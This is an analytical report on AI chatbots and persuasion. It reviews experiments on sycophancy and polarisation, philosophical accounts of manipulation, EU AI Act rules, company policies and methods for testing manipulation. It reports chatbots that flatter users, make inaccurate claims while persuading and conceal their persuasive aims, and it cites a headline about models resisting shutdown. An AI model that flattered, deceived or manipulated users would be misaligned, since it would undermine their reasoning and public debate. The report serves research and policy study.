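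Tappin objects to inferring harm from these results. The experiments compare a sycophantic chatbot with a non-sycophantic one, and one experiment instructed the non-sycophantic chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Without a sycophantic chatbot, few people would have consulted one that condemned them. They might have gone to a spouse or a friend, who could easily be more flattering than the sycophantic chatbot. The human replies in the first part of the study came from strangers on Reddit, advice columnists and other people with no relationship to protect. Tappin doesn't claim that friends do flatter more, and he thinks the study does a good job of measuring the difference between more and less sycophantic AI.

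The live chat also lacked a control group that didn't discuss the conflict. The two groups ended about one point apart on the rating scale for being in the right, and the critical chatbot might have caused the whole difference.

In the second experiment of Cheng and colleagues' paper, which predates Tappin's essay, the same reply had about the same effect whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it. Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign that labelling AI won't protect people, and argue that chatbots make flattery available on a much larger scale. The result also strengthens Tappin's point, because if flattery works equally well from either source, the harm from switching to a chatbot depends on whether the chatbot flatters more, or more often, than whoever it replaces.

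### An ordinary chatbot that brought people closer together

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) did include a comparison without a chatbot. In March 2026, 1,510 Americans each made ten decisions drawn from a set of 30, such as how much to invest in shares or how much money to give a stranger. For each decision, they first said which way they were leaning. They then either made their final choice straight away or first talked with a chatbot for about three minutes. The chatbot was either a baseline version, designed to resemble ordinary ChatGPT, or a version with an extra instruction to help them "feel confident in the way they're leaning".

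The baseline chatbot was already sycophantic, as 62% of the considerations it raised, on average, supported the user's leaning. The extra instruction increased that to 77%. The researchers measured polarisation as the gap between the average choices of people who leaned towards a higher answer and people who leaned towards a lower one. After the baseline chat, those who leaned higher made choices 0.113 standard deviations lower than without a chat, and those who leaned lower made choices 0.103 higher, so the gap was 0.216 smaller. After the more sycophantic chat, the gap was only 0.033 smaller than without a chat, a difference that could be due to chance.

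Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 experts, 82% of whom expected the chatbot to widen the gap. It narrowed the gap instead, which the researchers explain by noting that even a flattering chatbot mentions things the user hasn't considered. Suppose a resident who leans towards the road charge has thought of five arguments for it and one against. A mildly sycophantic chatbot gives her three arguments for the charge and two against. If she already knew all three arguments for it and one of the two against, the only new argument is against her view. A more sycophantic chatbot that left out the arguments against would tell her nothing new, so her opinion wouldn't change.

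Some of the results support this explanation. On tasks with a correct answer, the baseline chatbot reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations. The share of supporting arguments predicted the change in the gap better than flattery did, much as facts mattered more than validation in Rathje and colleagues' third experiment. The size of the effect is less certain because three of the decisions had only two options, so people could move only away from their first leaning, and random noise would make the sides look closer. When the researchers replaced those choices with a measure of how sure people were, the gap shrank by 0.13 standard deviations instead of about 0.21.

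Only one of the 30 tasks clearly asked for a political opinion, and it concerned a hypothetical policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 and cause 10% inflation. A task called voting was a game in which people could pay 30 cents to vote for something that would earn them $2. In another, people divided a contest's prize money between the winner and the loser, which relates to redistribution but not to any party. The baseline chatbot did not significantly polarise opinion on the inflation policy, and the only task in which it showed a sign of widening the gap was about the price of coffee. But the inflation policy isn't associated with a party, and Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may have stronger effects on topics tied to people's identity.

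| Chatbot | Political attitudes (Rathje and colleagues) | Mostly economic decisions (Conlon and Schwardmann) |
|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | No significant rise in extremity | Gap smaller by 0.22 SD |
| Told to support the user | Extremity up 2.68 points | No clear change in the gap |
| Told to challenge the user | Extremity down 2.28 points | Not tested |

In both studies, a more sycophantic chatbot left people further apart than a less sycophantic one, but the studies differ on where the ordinary product falls. Political opinions may be harder to moderate because people have already heard the other side's main arguments, or the instructions in the political study may have made the chatbot agree more strongly. Testing both sets of instructions on the same political questions would show which explanation is right.

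The baseline chatbot made people 0.12 to 0.14 standard deviations more certain of their choices even as it brought the two sides closer together. Greater certainty therefore doesn't by itself show that opinion has become more extreme.

The studies also seem to disagree about whether people want sycophancy. Participants in Rathje and colleagues' study preferred agreeable chatbots, and those in Cheng and colleagues' study rated sycophantic replies more highly. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's study liked the more sycophantic version slightly less and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. However, that study compared it with a chatbot that was already friendly, not one that challenged or condemned them. People may want some agreement but find more of it useless. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 54 other models, all of which raised more supporting than opposing considerations,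 and found no significant upward trend since 2024.

### When the chatbot belongs to a party

Agreement can mean different things depending on who agrees. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 Democrats and Republicans each chose a political issue and wrote down their position. Each then had up to four exchanges with a chatbot that presented itself as a supporter of their own party or the other one, and that either agreed or disagreed with them. The researchers assigned the chatbot's party and its position separately.

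The researchers measured affective polarisation, which is how much warmer people feel towards their own party than towards the other. The baseline was the chatbot from the person's own party that agreed with them.

| Chatbot | Affective polarisation | Perceived gap between the parties on the issue |
|---|---|---|
| Own party, agrees | baseline | baseline |
| Own party, disagrees | −3.1 points | −4.6 points |
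| Other party, agrees | −5.3 points | −9.6 points |
| Other party, disagrees | −3.0 points | not reported here |

With a chatbot from the person's own party, agreement left affective polarisation 3.1 points higher than disagreement did. With one from the other party, agreement left it 2.3 points lower. Averaged over both parties, agreement made a difference of about 0.4 points, so an experiment that ignored the chatbot's party would have found almost nothing. (The result for the disagreeing opponent disappeared when the researchers kept only people who had correctly identified the chatbot's stance.)

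None of the four chatbots measurably changed people's own positions. This seems to conflict with Rathje and colleagues' results, but participants rated how much they agreed with a summary of their own opinion, which they had just checked and edited. Many presumably rated it highly the first time and had little room to go higher. The conversations were also short, and the chatbots' instructions did not emphasize supplying facts.

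At least a month later, 1,627 people answered again. Almost all the differences had disappeared, although people who had met a disagreeing member of their own party still saw that party as further from their own view. Every group had a political conversation, so the experiment can't show whether an agreeing chatbot from someone's own party increases hostility or merely fails to reduce it.

### Sycophancy and a model's own political lean

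A chatbot can influence people without instructions to persuade or any tendency to agree, because its answers may favour one side. A sycophantic chatbot pushes supporters and opponents of the road charge in opposite directions, while one with a political lean pushes both the same way. If supporters move by *u* points and opponents by *d* points, each compared with a control group and counted as positive towards the charge, then

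common shift = (*u* + *d*) / 2

outward shift = (*u* − *d*) / 2.

If supporters move up by 5 points and opponents move down by 1, the common shift is 2 points and the outward shift is 3. A chatbot that leans slightly towards the charge but tends more strongly to agree with its user might produce this result.

The calculation describes how people moved but can't by itself explain why. According to Semafor's *AI flattery makes you meaner, study finds* (2026), the *Financial Times*'s data editor has argued that AI tends to draw users towards mainstream consensus and expert judgement. Suppose the experts' view of the charge is 60 on the scale, and a chatbot moves everyone a tenth of the way there. Supporters would go from 70 to 69 and opponents from 30 to 33, a common shift of 1 and an outward shift of −2. The chatbot would have both reduced polarisation and helped the charge.

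A researcher can help separate the causes by asking the chatbot the same question while posing as different users, then comparing the answers. Whatever the answers share reflects the model's lean, and differences between users reflect sycophancy. *AI Pandering* runs tests of this kind on ChatGPT and Grok. It examines how quickly sycophancy appears within a conversation and whether it carries over to later conversations on unrelated topics. It also tests whether the chatbots adapt restaurant and book recommendations to a user's politics.

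A chatbot that hasn't been told to persuade may still influence people, perhaps most on unfamiliar subjects. PsyPost's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* describes an experiment in which people read short summaries of the 1919 Seattle general strike and of student protests in 1968. The researchers chose these events because few people today know much about them, and expected that a short text about something like the September 11 attacks would have less effect. Political slant in ordinary answers, like deliberate persuasion, could therefore matter more for a local referendum than for a national election. However, the participants were asked to read the summaries, which is different from looking for an answer themselves.

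### Compared with like-minded people

People can find agreement without a chatbot. Kim and colleagues treat talking with a member of one's own party who agrees as the normal form of political discussion, because people mostly talk politics with others who share their views. Social psychologists have long found that like-minded groups often become more extreme as they talk, which they call group polarisation.

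The excess effect of a sycophantic chatbot depends on which conversations it replaces. Suppose the chatbot moves people 3 points outward, an evening with like-minded friends moves them 4 points outward, and an open debate moves them 2 points inward. The chatbot's excess effect is then 1 point inward if it replaces the evening with friends and 5 points outward if it replaces the debate.

| What the chatbot replaces | Excess outward shift |
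|---|---|
| No political conversation | 3 − 0 = 3 points |
| Like-minded friends | 3 − 4 = −1 point |
| Open debate | 3 − (−2) = 5 points |

Friends could have a larger effect than a sycophantic chatbot because people care what their friends think and may adopt a stronger view to fit in. But a resident's friends might share her party and still disagree with her about the road charge, whereas the chatbot can agree with her on every issue. It is also available whenever she wants to talk, so it may add to conversations with friends instead of replacing them.

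A chatbot's agreement may also affect the user's next conversation. Song and colleagues, in their experiment on preparing for an online discussion, suggest that a supportive chatbot's agreeable tone may have encouraged people to use more affirming language with their human partner. An agreeable chatbot might therefore make someone more certain of a view and more pleasant to argue with, which is another reason to measure willingness to hear the other side separately from extremity.

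A direct comparison would randomly assign people to a sycophantic chatbot, an ordinary chatbot, a like-minded person or a neutral chat, then record how far and in which direction their opinions moved, how certain they were, and what they chose to read next. It would need thousands of people in each group to detect a difference as small as the 1-point gap between the chatbot and the friends in the example.

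## What separates manipulation from informed persuasion?

A chatbot can shift people's opinions by arguing for a side or by agreeing with them, but the size of the shift doesn't show whether the chatbot manipulated anyone. Judging that requires a definition of manipulation. Most philosophers place manipulation somewhere between rational persuasion, which gives people reasons, and coercion, which leaves them no reasonable alternative, but they disagree about which kinds of influence in between count as manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, last revised March 2026) sorts most theories into three groups, which define manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure. It treats hidden influence as a form of bypassing reason, but hidden influence matters enough in debates about technology to consider separately.

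### Four accounts and their counterexamples

The usual example of bypassing reason is a subliminal advertisement that makes people want a drink without their noticing that they saw anything, though such advertisements probably work much less well than people imagine. Defining manipulation as influence that bypasses reason is too narrow if taken literally, because someone who gives in to a guilt trip has usually thought about it, perhaps at length. Widening the definition to cover every influence that isn't rational makes it too broad. A graphic picture on a cigarette packet may teach a smoker nothing new, and an applicant who dresses up for an interview gives little evidence of what she is like on other days, yet few people would call either one manipulative.

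Defenders reply that manipulation makes a person's reasoning worse instead of bypassing it. In Massimo Renzo's version, a manipulator exploits people's ability to reason so that they respond badly to the reasons they have. The guilt trip then counts as manipulation, because the victim reasons from an exaggerated sense of what she owes. The cigarette packet does not, because it may help a smoker act on a reason he already has. But the reply depends on knowing which reasons a person has, and people often disagree about that in politics. A supporter of the road charge thinks cleaner air is a strong reason to vote for it, while an opponent may think it hardly matters compared with the cost.

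The philosopher Robert Noggle described manipulation as a kind of trickery. In 1996 he proposed that beliefs, desires and emotions each have standards, and that a manipulator tries to make another person's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of them. False beliefs fall short, as do emotions that don't suit the situation and attention that dwells on something less important to the choice. Iago manipulates Othello this way by giving him false beliefs and stirring unwarranted suspicion.

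Nagging is a problem for this account because it needn't create any false beliefs, as when a teenager asks for a new phone forty times a day. The same is true of much peer pressure and emotional blackmail. In a 2025 book, Noggle replies that such pressure works by getting people to act against their own better judgement, which is also a mistake. The parent buys the phone while still thinking it is a bad idea. But a parent might reasonably decide that buying the phone is worth it for a quiet evening, and then it is hard to say what the mistake was.

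*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Roessler and Susser, 2019) defines online manipulation as covert influence that targets and exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) discusses cases such as advertisements aimed at vulnerable teenagers and psychological profiling of voters. It considers an influence hidden if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. Manipulation threatens autonomy because people can't examine an influence they don't know about.

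Nagging is also a counterexample to the view that manipulation must be hidden, because it is obvious to the person being nagged. Some defenders of the view therefore say that only the manipulator's intentions must be hidden. That fits a false friend like Iago, who conceals his aims, but a nagging teenager's intention is as obvious as the nagging. A defender could still insist that nagging isn't manipulation, but that would depart from how most people use the word.

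Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King give an example of manipulation as pressure. A doctor makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug, and the patient takes it to stay on good terms, without being convinced. The view that manipulation is pressure covers nagging but not Iago, who misleads Othello without pressuring him. Most defenders of the view accept this and claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation. Several philosophers therefore define manipulation as either trickery or pressure, which covers most of the examples but doesn't explain what the two have in common.

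Others doubt that any definition of manipulation will work. Anne Barnhill suggests that, for many practical purposes, people should identify the feature that prompted an accusation of manipulation and ask whether that kind of influence is objectionable. This seems the most useful approach to chatbots. A voter needs to know whether the chatbot lied or concealed who was paying for it, but doesn't need to know whether that counts as manipulation.

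### Whether influence survives a reply

All these accounts examine what one party does to another, while theories of public deliberation also consider whether anyone else can answer. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that people can justifiably rely on an opinion only if others are free to contradict it. He also thought they should hear opposing arguments from people who believe them, since a half-hearted summary by people who reject them won't do the arguments justice.

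The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas set out conditions for such a discussion. Everyone can take part, question any claim and introduce new ones. Participants mean what they say, and nobody uses force or threats. He knew that real discussions only approach this ideal. By a standard drawn from these two thinkers, influence is legitimate if it holds up when people can reply on equal terms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political theorist Keith Dowding adds that persuaders should not appeal to reasons they don't accept or emotions they don't share.

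Applying this standard can lead to a different conclusion than examining a single conversation. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 residents an honest case for the road charge. If they also hear from opponents, this is ordinary advocacy. If the chatbot is the only source most of them consult, nobody has tested the opinions they form, even though the conversations are identical. The standard therefore suits a town's whole debate better than a single exchange within it, since a friend's honest advice is not illegitimate just because no opponent was present.

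"Equal terms" is a demanding condition because an opponent needs enough time to reply as well as the right to do so. The full-speed AI made about 37 claims per conversation. If an opponent needed 25 words to answer each one, typing the replies at the debaters' pace would take 27 minutes, about twice as long as the typical conversation.

Privacy creates another inequality. Opponents of the charge can read a leaflet and answer it, but they can't see what a chatbot tells each resident. It could promise cyclists that the money will pay for bike lanes and promise drivers that all the money will go on road repairs, and nobody would be able to notice the contradiction. A campaign could reduce this problem by publishing the chatbot's instructions and letting opponents test it.

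If an argument still persuades people after an opponent has replied, that is evidence that the argument is good, but not proof. A false claim can persuade them too if the opponent argued poorly or the audience was tired. In the experiment with COVID-19 claims, about three in ten answers were still wrong after a debate between two AIs.

### Four test cases

The accounts give different verdicts on four things a persuader might do in the road-charge town.

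| Case | Worsening reasoning | Trickery | Hidden influence | Pressure | Survives reply on equal terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate but one-sided facts | Possibly | If the source poses as balanced | If the source hides its side | No | Yes, if opponents can supply the rest |
| A flood of claims too fast to check | Probably | If the claims or their number mislead | Partly | Possibly | No |
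| Flattery before a recommendation | Probably | If the praise is insincere | If its purpose isn't obvious | Slightly | The flattery gives opponents nothing to answer |
| A false claim the speaker believes | Disputed | Disputed | No | No | No, if opponents can expose the error |

In the one-sided case, a chatbot accurately reports that traffic fell during the trial but leaves out that shift workers would pay £5 a day. The resident forms no false belief about traffic, although on Noggle's 1996 account she may be attending to the wrong things. The omission is more serious if the chatbot introduced itself as a neutral guide, because she will wrongly believe that she has heard the main considerations. A speaker in a debate can leave out the same fact without misleading the audience much, since they know which side the speaker is on and expect the opponent to mention it.

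For the flood of claims, suppose that all 37 are true and the chatbot openly works for the campaign. The resident still can't weigh so many claims in 15 minutes, and she may take their number as a sign that the case is strong. She may also give in because she is tired, which the philosopher Michael Cholbi has discussed as a route to bad decisions. The deliberative standard gives the clearest objection and also suggests a remedy. The same 37 claims would make a useful briefing if she could save the transcript, check it later and hear the other side's answer.

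In the third case, the chatbot tells a resident that she has obviously thought harder about transport than most people, and then recommends voting for the charge. Charm is one of the standard counterexamples to the trickery account, because enjoying a compliment isn't a mistake. Insincere praise can still trick her if it makes her overrate her own judgement or the chatbot's. An opponent can rebut an argument about traffic but has nothing to rebut in a compliment. Still, candidates praise the good sense of local voters all the time and few people mind, so mild flattery may be manipulation of a fairly harmless kind. (It may not even be effective, since the experiments on sycophancy suggest that selective facts move opinion more than validation does.)

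Even philosophers who agree that manipulation is trickery disagree about the fourth case, in which a volunteer tells her neighbours about a hospital study that doesn't exist, though she believes it does. On Noggle's view, which *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) calls influencer-centered, the influencer's own standards matter. Because the volunteer thinks the study is real, she has misinformed her neighbours without manipulating them. Others, including Jason Hanna, apply an objective standard, under which it matters that the belief is false, whatever the speaker thought.

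A campaigner might invent a study that, by coincidence, exists. On the influencer-centred view he tried to manipulate people, but on the objective view he gave them a true belief. The volunteer's case is the reverse, since the volunteer misinformed the neighbours by honest mistake. That mistake does the neighbours as much damage as a lie, but an honest person who learns of it will stop repeating it.

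### Can a chatbot manipulate without intending to?

It is unclear whether a chatbot that cites a non-existent study believes anything. If manipulation requires an intention to mislead, and chatbots have no intentions, then nothing a chatbot does is manipulation.

That requirement seems too strong even for people. Marcia Baron argues that someone can manipulate by aiming to get their way and being reckless about how they do it. Kate Manne describes a woman, Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. Joan is manipulatively trying to make them feel guilty, although she doesn't consciously intend to.

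Some philosophers would call a machine's influence "manipulation-like" and reserve "manipulation" for people. Michael Klenk more usefully defines manipulation as influencing someone without caring whether the method reveals reasons to them. A related approach is to ask whether the designers showed this carelessness by failing to make sure that their system would avoid manipulative methods.

The reward model in the 2025 British experiments selected among draft replies by their predicted effect on the person's opinion, whether or not the chosen reply was true or relevant. On Klenk's account, this method looks manipulative even when the chosen reply is a sound argument.

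This may seem harsh, because a campaign that tests ten leaflets and prints the most effective one chooses in much the same way. But if the campaign first checked the leaflets for accuracy and relevance, it did care whether they gave people good reasons. A company could apply the same check to a chatbot's drafts. An investigator can tell whether it did by looking at how the company trained and instructed the chatbot, without settling whether the chatbot has a mind. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* takes a similar approach. It includes deliberateness in its definition of manipulation, but measures how often a model uses manipulative cues.

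### What the EU prohibition requires

According to Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator, the prohibitions in Article 5 of the AI Act have applied since 2 February 2025. The Commission's original proposal for Article 5(1)(a) covered only subliminal techniques, and the European Parliament pressed for the addition of manipulative and deceptive ones, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* divide the final wording into four conditions, all of which must hold:

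1. Someone places the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

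The ban doesn't require proof that a person intended the manipulation, despite the word "purposefully". The Commission reads it as covering systems that learned manipulative techniques from their training data, or because the people rating their answers rewarded those techniques. Incidental manipulation falls outside the ban if the provider took suitable precautions. False statements that a model produces by accident may also fall outside it if the company warned users, built in safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive contexts. The Commission lists elections among those contexts, so a campaign whose chatbot cited an imaginary hospital study would find it harder to rely on this exception than the maker of a general-purpose chatbot.

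To establish the third condition, authorities normally consider the average person in the group the system affects. They don't have to show that anyone's behaviour has changed, only that the system is likely to change it or capable of doing so. The Commission suggests taking guidance from consumer law, under which even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts a decision, so a one-sided selection of facts could still be prohibited. The ban doesn't cover lawful persuasion or minor effects. Telling people that they are talking to an AI reduces the risk of deception but doesn't guarantee that the system is lawful.

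Significant harm will probably be the hardest condition to prove in politics. The Commission mainly lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, though wider harm to society can add to these. Suppose a false study persuades a shift worker to support the road charge. At £5 a day for 220 working days, the charge would cost her £1,100 a year, but only if it passed, which depends on thousands of other votes. A deceptive political chatbot could easily meet the first three conditions and still fall outside this prohibition. The Commission also says that authorities should interpret the prohibitions narrowly. Its guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the article means (European Commission, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025).

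Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* separates process harm, the wrong of undermining someone's reasoning, from outcome harm, which depends on whether the person changed a belief or behaviour to their own disadvantage. If a chatbot lies to a resident and the resident doesn't believe it, the chatbot has caused only process harm. The EU prohibition would cover that lie only if it was at least reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

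### What Google and OpenAI restrict

Google's Frontier Safety Framework is the company's plan for severe risks from its most advanced models. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation, a threshold at which a model without extra safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the definition, which covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes contexts. In March 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) still described the threshold as exploratory.

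Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) still lists harmful manipulation as a misuse risk. Google has to assess what a model could do if misused before first releasing it outside the company, and doesn't need to find that the model has deceived anyone. The misuse category fits a campaign that deploys a manipulative chatbot better than it fits a general-purpose chatbot that starts flattering users on its own.

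Google can still release a model that reaches the threshold if it judges that safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. It may consider whether rival models already offer similar capabilities with few safeguards, in which case its own release would add little risk. Like the excess effect, this is a comparison with a counterfactual, but the alternative is another company's AI instead of a human advocate or an open debate.

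OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of severe risks in its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and left it mainly to its rules on use and model behaviour. The usage policies that took effect in October 2025 prohibit political campaigning and lobbying with its services, and separately prohibit manipulating or deceiving people and exploiting their vulnerabilities. To enforce the campaigning rule, OpenAI needs to show only what the customer used the service for, so even a completely honest chatbot campaigning for the road charge would break it. The 2025 editions of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, instead let a model write general persuasive political material but not material meant to manipulate the views of particular people or groups.

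### What an observer can check

Four features recur across these accounts and rules. An outsider could check all four using the transcripts, the chatbot's instructions and a few answers from the user, without knowing what anyone intended.

- Truth: how many of the checkable claims were accurate, whether an omission left a false impression, and whether the chatbot stopped repeating a claim after someone corrected it.
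- Openness about purpose: whether the person knew who was running the chatbot and that it was trying to persuade them. A label that identifies it only as an AI doesn't meet this test.
- Room to question: whether the person had time to check claims, got straight answers to objections, could leave easily and could hear from the other side.
- Use of vulnerability: whether the chatbot used a fear, a need for approval or a lack of knowledge to get around the person's judgement. Telling a night-shift nurse what the charge would cost her is relevant information. If she has mentioned panic attacks, describing in frightening detail what exhaust fumes might do to her exploits them.

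## How can an experiment tell manipulation from informed persuasion?

Researchers can use a chatbot's transcripts to check whether its claims were true and whether it was open about its purpose. In an experiment, they can also change one feature of the conversation and see how persuasive the chatbot still is. The five main tests are checking the chatbot's accuracy, telling people what it is trying to do, removing part of its argument, counting its manipulative tactics, and measuring what people learned. Each test misses some manipulation and makes some honest persuasion look manipulative.

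### Accuracy

Informed persuasion needs accurate reasons, so the obvious test is to look for false claims. Checking them by hand is impractical in a large study, since the chatbots in the 2025 British experiments made 466,769 claims. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore automated the work in two stages:

1. A model reads each conversation and picks out the statements that someone could check.
2. A second model searches the web for each statement and rates its accuracy from 0 to 100. A rating above 50 counts as accurate.

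Professional fact-checkers rated some of the same claims, and their ratings correlated with the model's at 0.84. This is close agreement, but the model could still be consistently harsher than the fact-checkers, and the correlation doesn't show how many true claims were scored below 50. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how often such systems make mistakes. In that study, GPT-4o with web search judged whether 55 news items were real or fabricated, and got 6 wrong (11%). Each item was a headline with a picture, so the task differed from checking a claim about policy.

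Even a modest error rate matters when most claims are true. Suppose that 10% of a chatbot's claims are false, and that the checker catches 85% of the false ones but also flags 10% of the true ones. It will report that

0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 17.5%

of the claims are false, and more than half of the claims it flags will be true. Comparisons between chatbots hold up better. If the checker makes the same errors with both, the gap it reports is the real gap multiplied by 0.85 − 0.10 = 0.75, so the errors make a difference look smaller but can't create one. They can create one if the checker errs more often with one chatbot, perhaps because that chatbot makes obscure claims that a web search can't confirm.

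In the British experiments, the model rated 81% of claims accurate overall. Most changes that made chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate.

| Change | Persuasive effect | Share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | +3.5 pp | −12.5 pp |
| Reward model added to open models | +2.3 pp | −2.2 pp |
| Open models fine-tuned on successful conversations | +0.3 pp (could be chance) | +4.9 pp |
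| Most persuasive combination instead of average condition | +6.5 pp | −14.0 pp |

The instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence worked best for persuasion, but it also made the most persuasive models less accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% under other instructions to 62% under this one. For GPT-4.5, it fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

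Multiplying the average number of claims per conversation by the average share that were inaccurate gives a rough count of the inaccurate claims a listener heard. The most persuasive combination made about 6.8 per conversation (22.5 × 0.30), compared with about 0.9 (5.6 × 0.16) in the average condition. But it also made more than three times as many accurate claims, about 15.8 instead of 4.7.

The false claims may be a by-product of making so many claims rather than the reason the chatbots persuaded people. Across all conditions, Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that inaccurate claims added to persuasion after accounting for the total number of claims. They also told one large open model to use fabricated information, which did not make it significantly more persuasive. But the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so it was a weak test of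 whether false claims help persuade people.

In all three countries where Lin and colleagues ran their election experiments, chatbots arguing for the right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims. The models may have had poorer material for those candidates, or the checking may have been harsher on sources the right relies on. Researchers could test the second explanation by having people from both sides check the same claims without knowing which chatbot made them.

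Listeners don't seem to do this checking themselves. In the 2026 contest between AI and expert humans, Hackenburg and colleagues asked people whether their partner had "lied or made things up". The answers correlated at only 0.05 with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate, so inaccuracy accounted for about 0.25% of the variation in suspicion (0.05²). Accurate and inaccurate claims were also about equally strongly associated with persuasion. The researchers didn't randomly assign false claims, so this doesn't prove that a lie works as well as the truth, but it suggests that audiences can't be relied on to notice one. Some of the AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less so.

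An argument can also succeed without moving people towards the truth. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello and colleagues, 2026), which Hackenburg and colleagues cite, reports that AI can talk people into conspiracy beliefs. Earlier work by Costello and others showed that it can also talk people out of them.

An accuracy check would still pass some misleading conversations. A chatbot arguing for the road charge might say, correctly, that accidents rose in the week after the trial ended, but leave out that the roads had iced over, so the resident comes away with a false belief about the charge. The same check would fail a chatbot that gave last year's bus fare of £2 when the fare is now £2.20, although the mistake would hardly change anyone's mind.

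### Disclosure

People who change their minds because of good reasons should mostly keep their new view when they learn what the speaker wanted. If they changed their minds because they mistook an advocate for a neutral guide, telling them the speaker's aim beforehand should prevent much of the change.

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) ran an experiment in July 2026 in which 1,500 UK adults each discussed one of 60 policies with a version of GPT-5.6 that argued for it. The chatbot was always instructed to persuade with facts and evidence and not to reveal that goal, and only the notice that participants saw varied.

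| Notice | Average shift towards the policy |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| Label saying the content was AI-generated | 13.1 points |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

Intent disclosure reduced persuasion by 6.83 points compared with the label alone (95% confidence interval 4.40 to 9.26), and the estimates showed a reduction on all 60 policies. These averages suggest that disclosure cut persuasion by half. As with DiGiuseppe and Robison's bias warnings, the true reduction may be somewhat larger, because no group had a neutral chat.

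The AI label by itself made practically no difference, and the experiment ruled out an effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction. The label gave people little new information, since 98–99% of every group, including the one with no label, said afterwards that they had talked to an AI. Gallegos and colleagues (2026), whom Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite, got the same result with labels on written messages. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI. These results suggest that such a notice does little to protect people from a persuasive chatbot.

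Another study seems to contradict the result on intent. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why, then had GPT-4 argue against it. Belief fell by 10.9 points on a 0–100 scale in the standard version and by 9.1 points among people told beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. After adjusting for initial belief, the announcement weakened the effect by 1.8 points, with an interval from 6.1 points weaker to 2.5 points stronger.

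Chance may explain part of the contrast. The two estimates, 6.8 and 1.8, differ by 5.0 points, barely more than the margin of error of about 4.9. The conspiracy study's interval runs from a 56% cut in the original effect to a 23% gain. Its data are therefore easily compatible with a cut of a third but barely compatible with a cut of half, and Costello and colleagues put the probability that the announcement left at least half of the effect intact at 97% or more.

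The notices also revealed different things. Costello and colleagues announced an intention, while the British notice also showed people that someone had ordered the chatbot to hide its intention, which is a good reason to distrust the chatbot. All the British participants had already read that the conversation came from "a campaign promoting this policy", so even those who saw no notice had a strong hint of its purpose. The notice mainly added the method and the order to conceal. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that their experiment can't separate the effects of these elements.

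The subject probably matters too. Someone who has just told a machine why the moon landing was fake may already expect it to argue back. The reply, for example that a rod along the top held the flag out, is also equally sound whoever gives it. An argument for a policy depends more on whether the speaker has mentioned the drawbacks, so it makes sense to trust it less after learning that the speaker works for one side. A researcher could find out which explanation is right by using both subjects in one experiment and varying whether people learn of the intention, the method and the instruction to conceal.

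If people reasonably discount what campaigns say, even an honest campaign will lose persuasive power when it discloses its purpose. The disclosure test would then flag a party's chatbot as manipulative even if its arguments were accurate and balanced. The test would also miss open manipulation, because a guilt trip can work on someone who sees what the speaker is doing.

Asking people whether they felt manipulated doesn't solve the problem, because their answers can depend on what they know about the chatbot. In the British experiment, people who saw the full notice rated the conversation 0.62 points more manipulative on a seven-point scale than people who saw only the label, even though both groups talked to the same chatbot with the same instructions.

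### Content

A third test is to remove one element of the conversation and see whether the persuasion depends on it. Costello and colleagues did this in an experiment with 1,290 people who believed a conspiracy theory.

| Version | What changed | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | 10.9 points |
| Just-the-Facts | The AI had to inform people, not persuade them | 11.6 points |
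| Concise | The AI wrote about half as much | 13.8 points |
| Adversarial | The researchers presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 points |
| No Facts | The AI had to persuade without evidence, counterargument or reasoning | 3.8 points |

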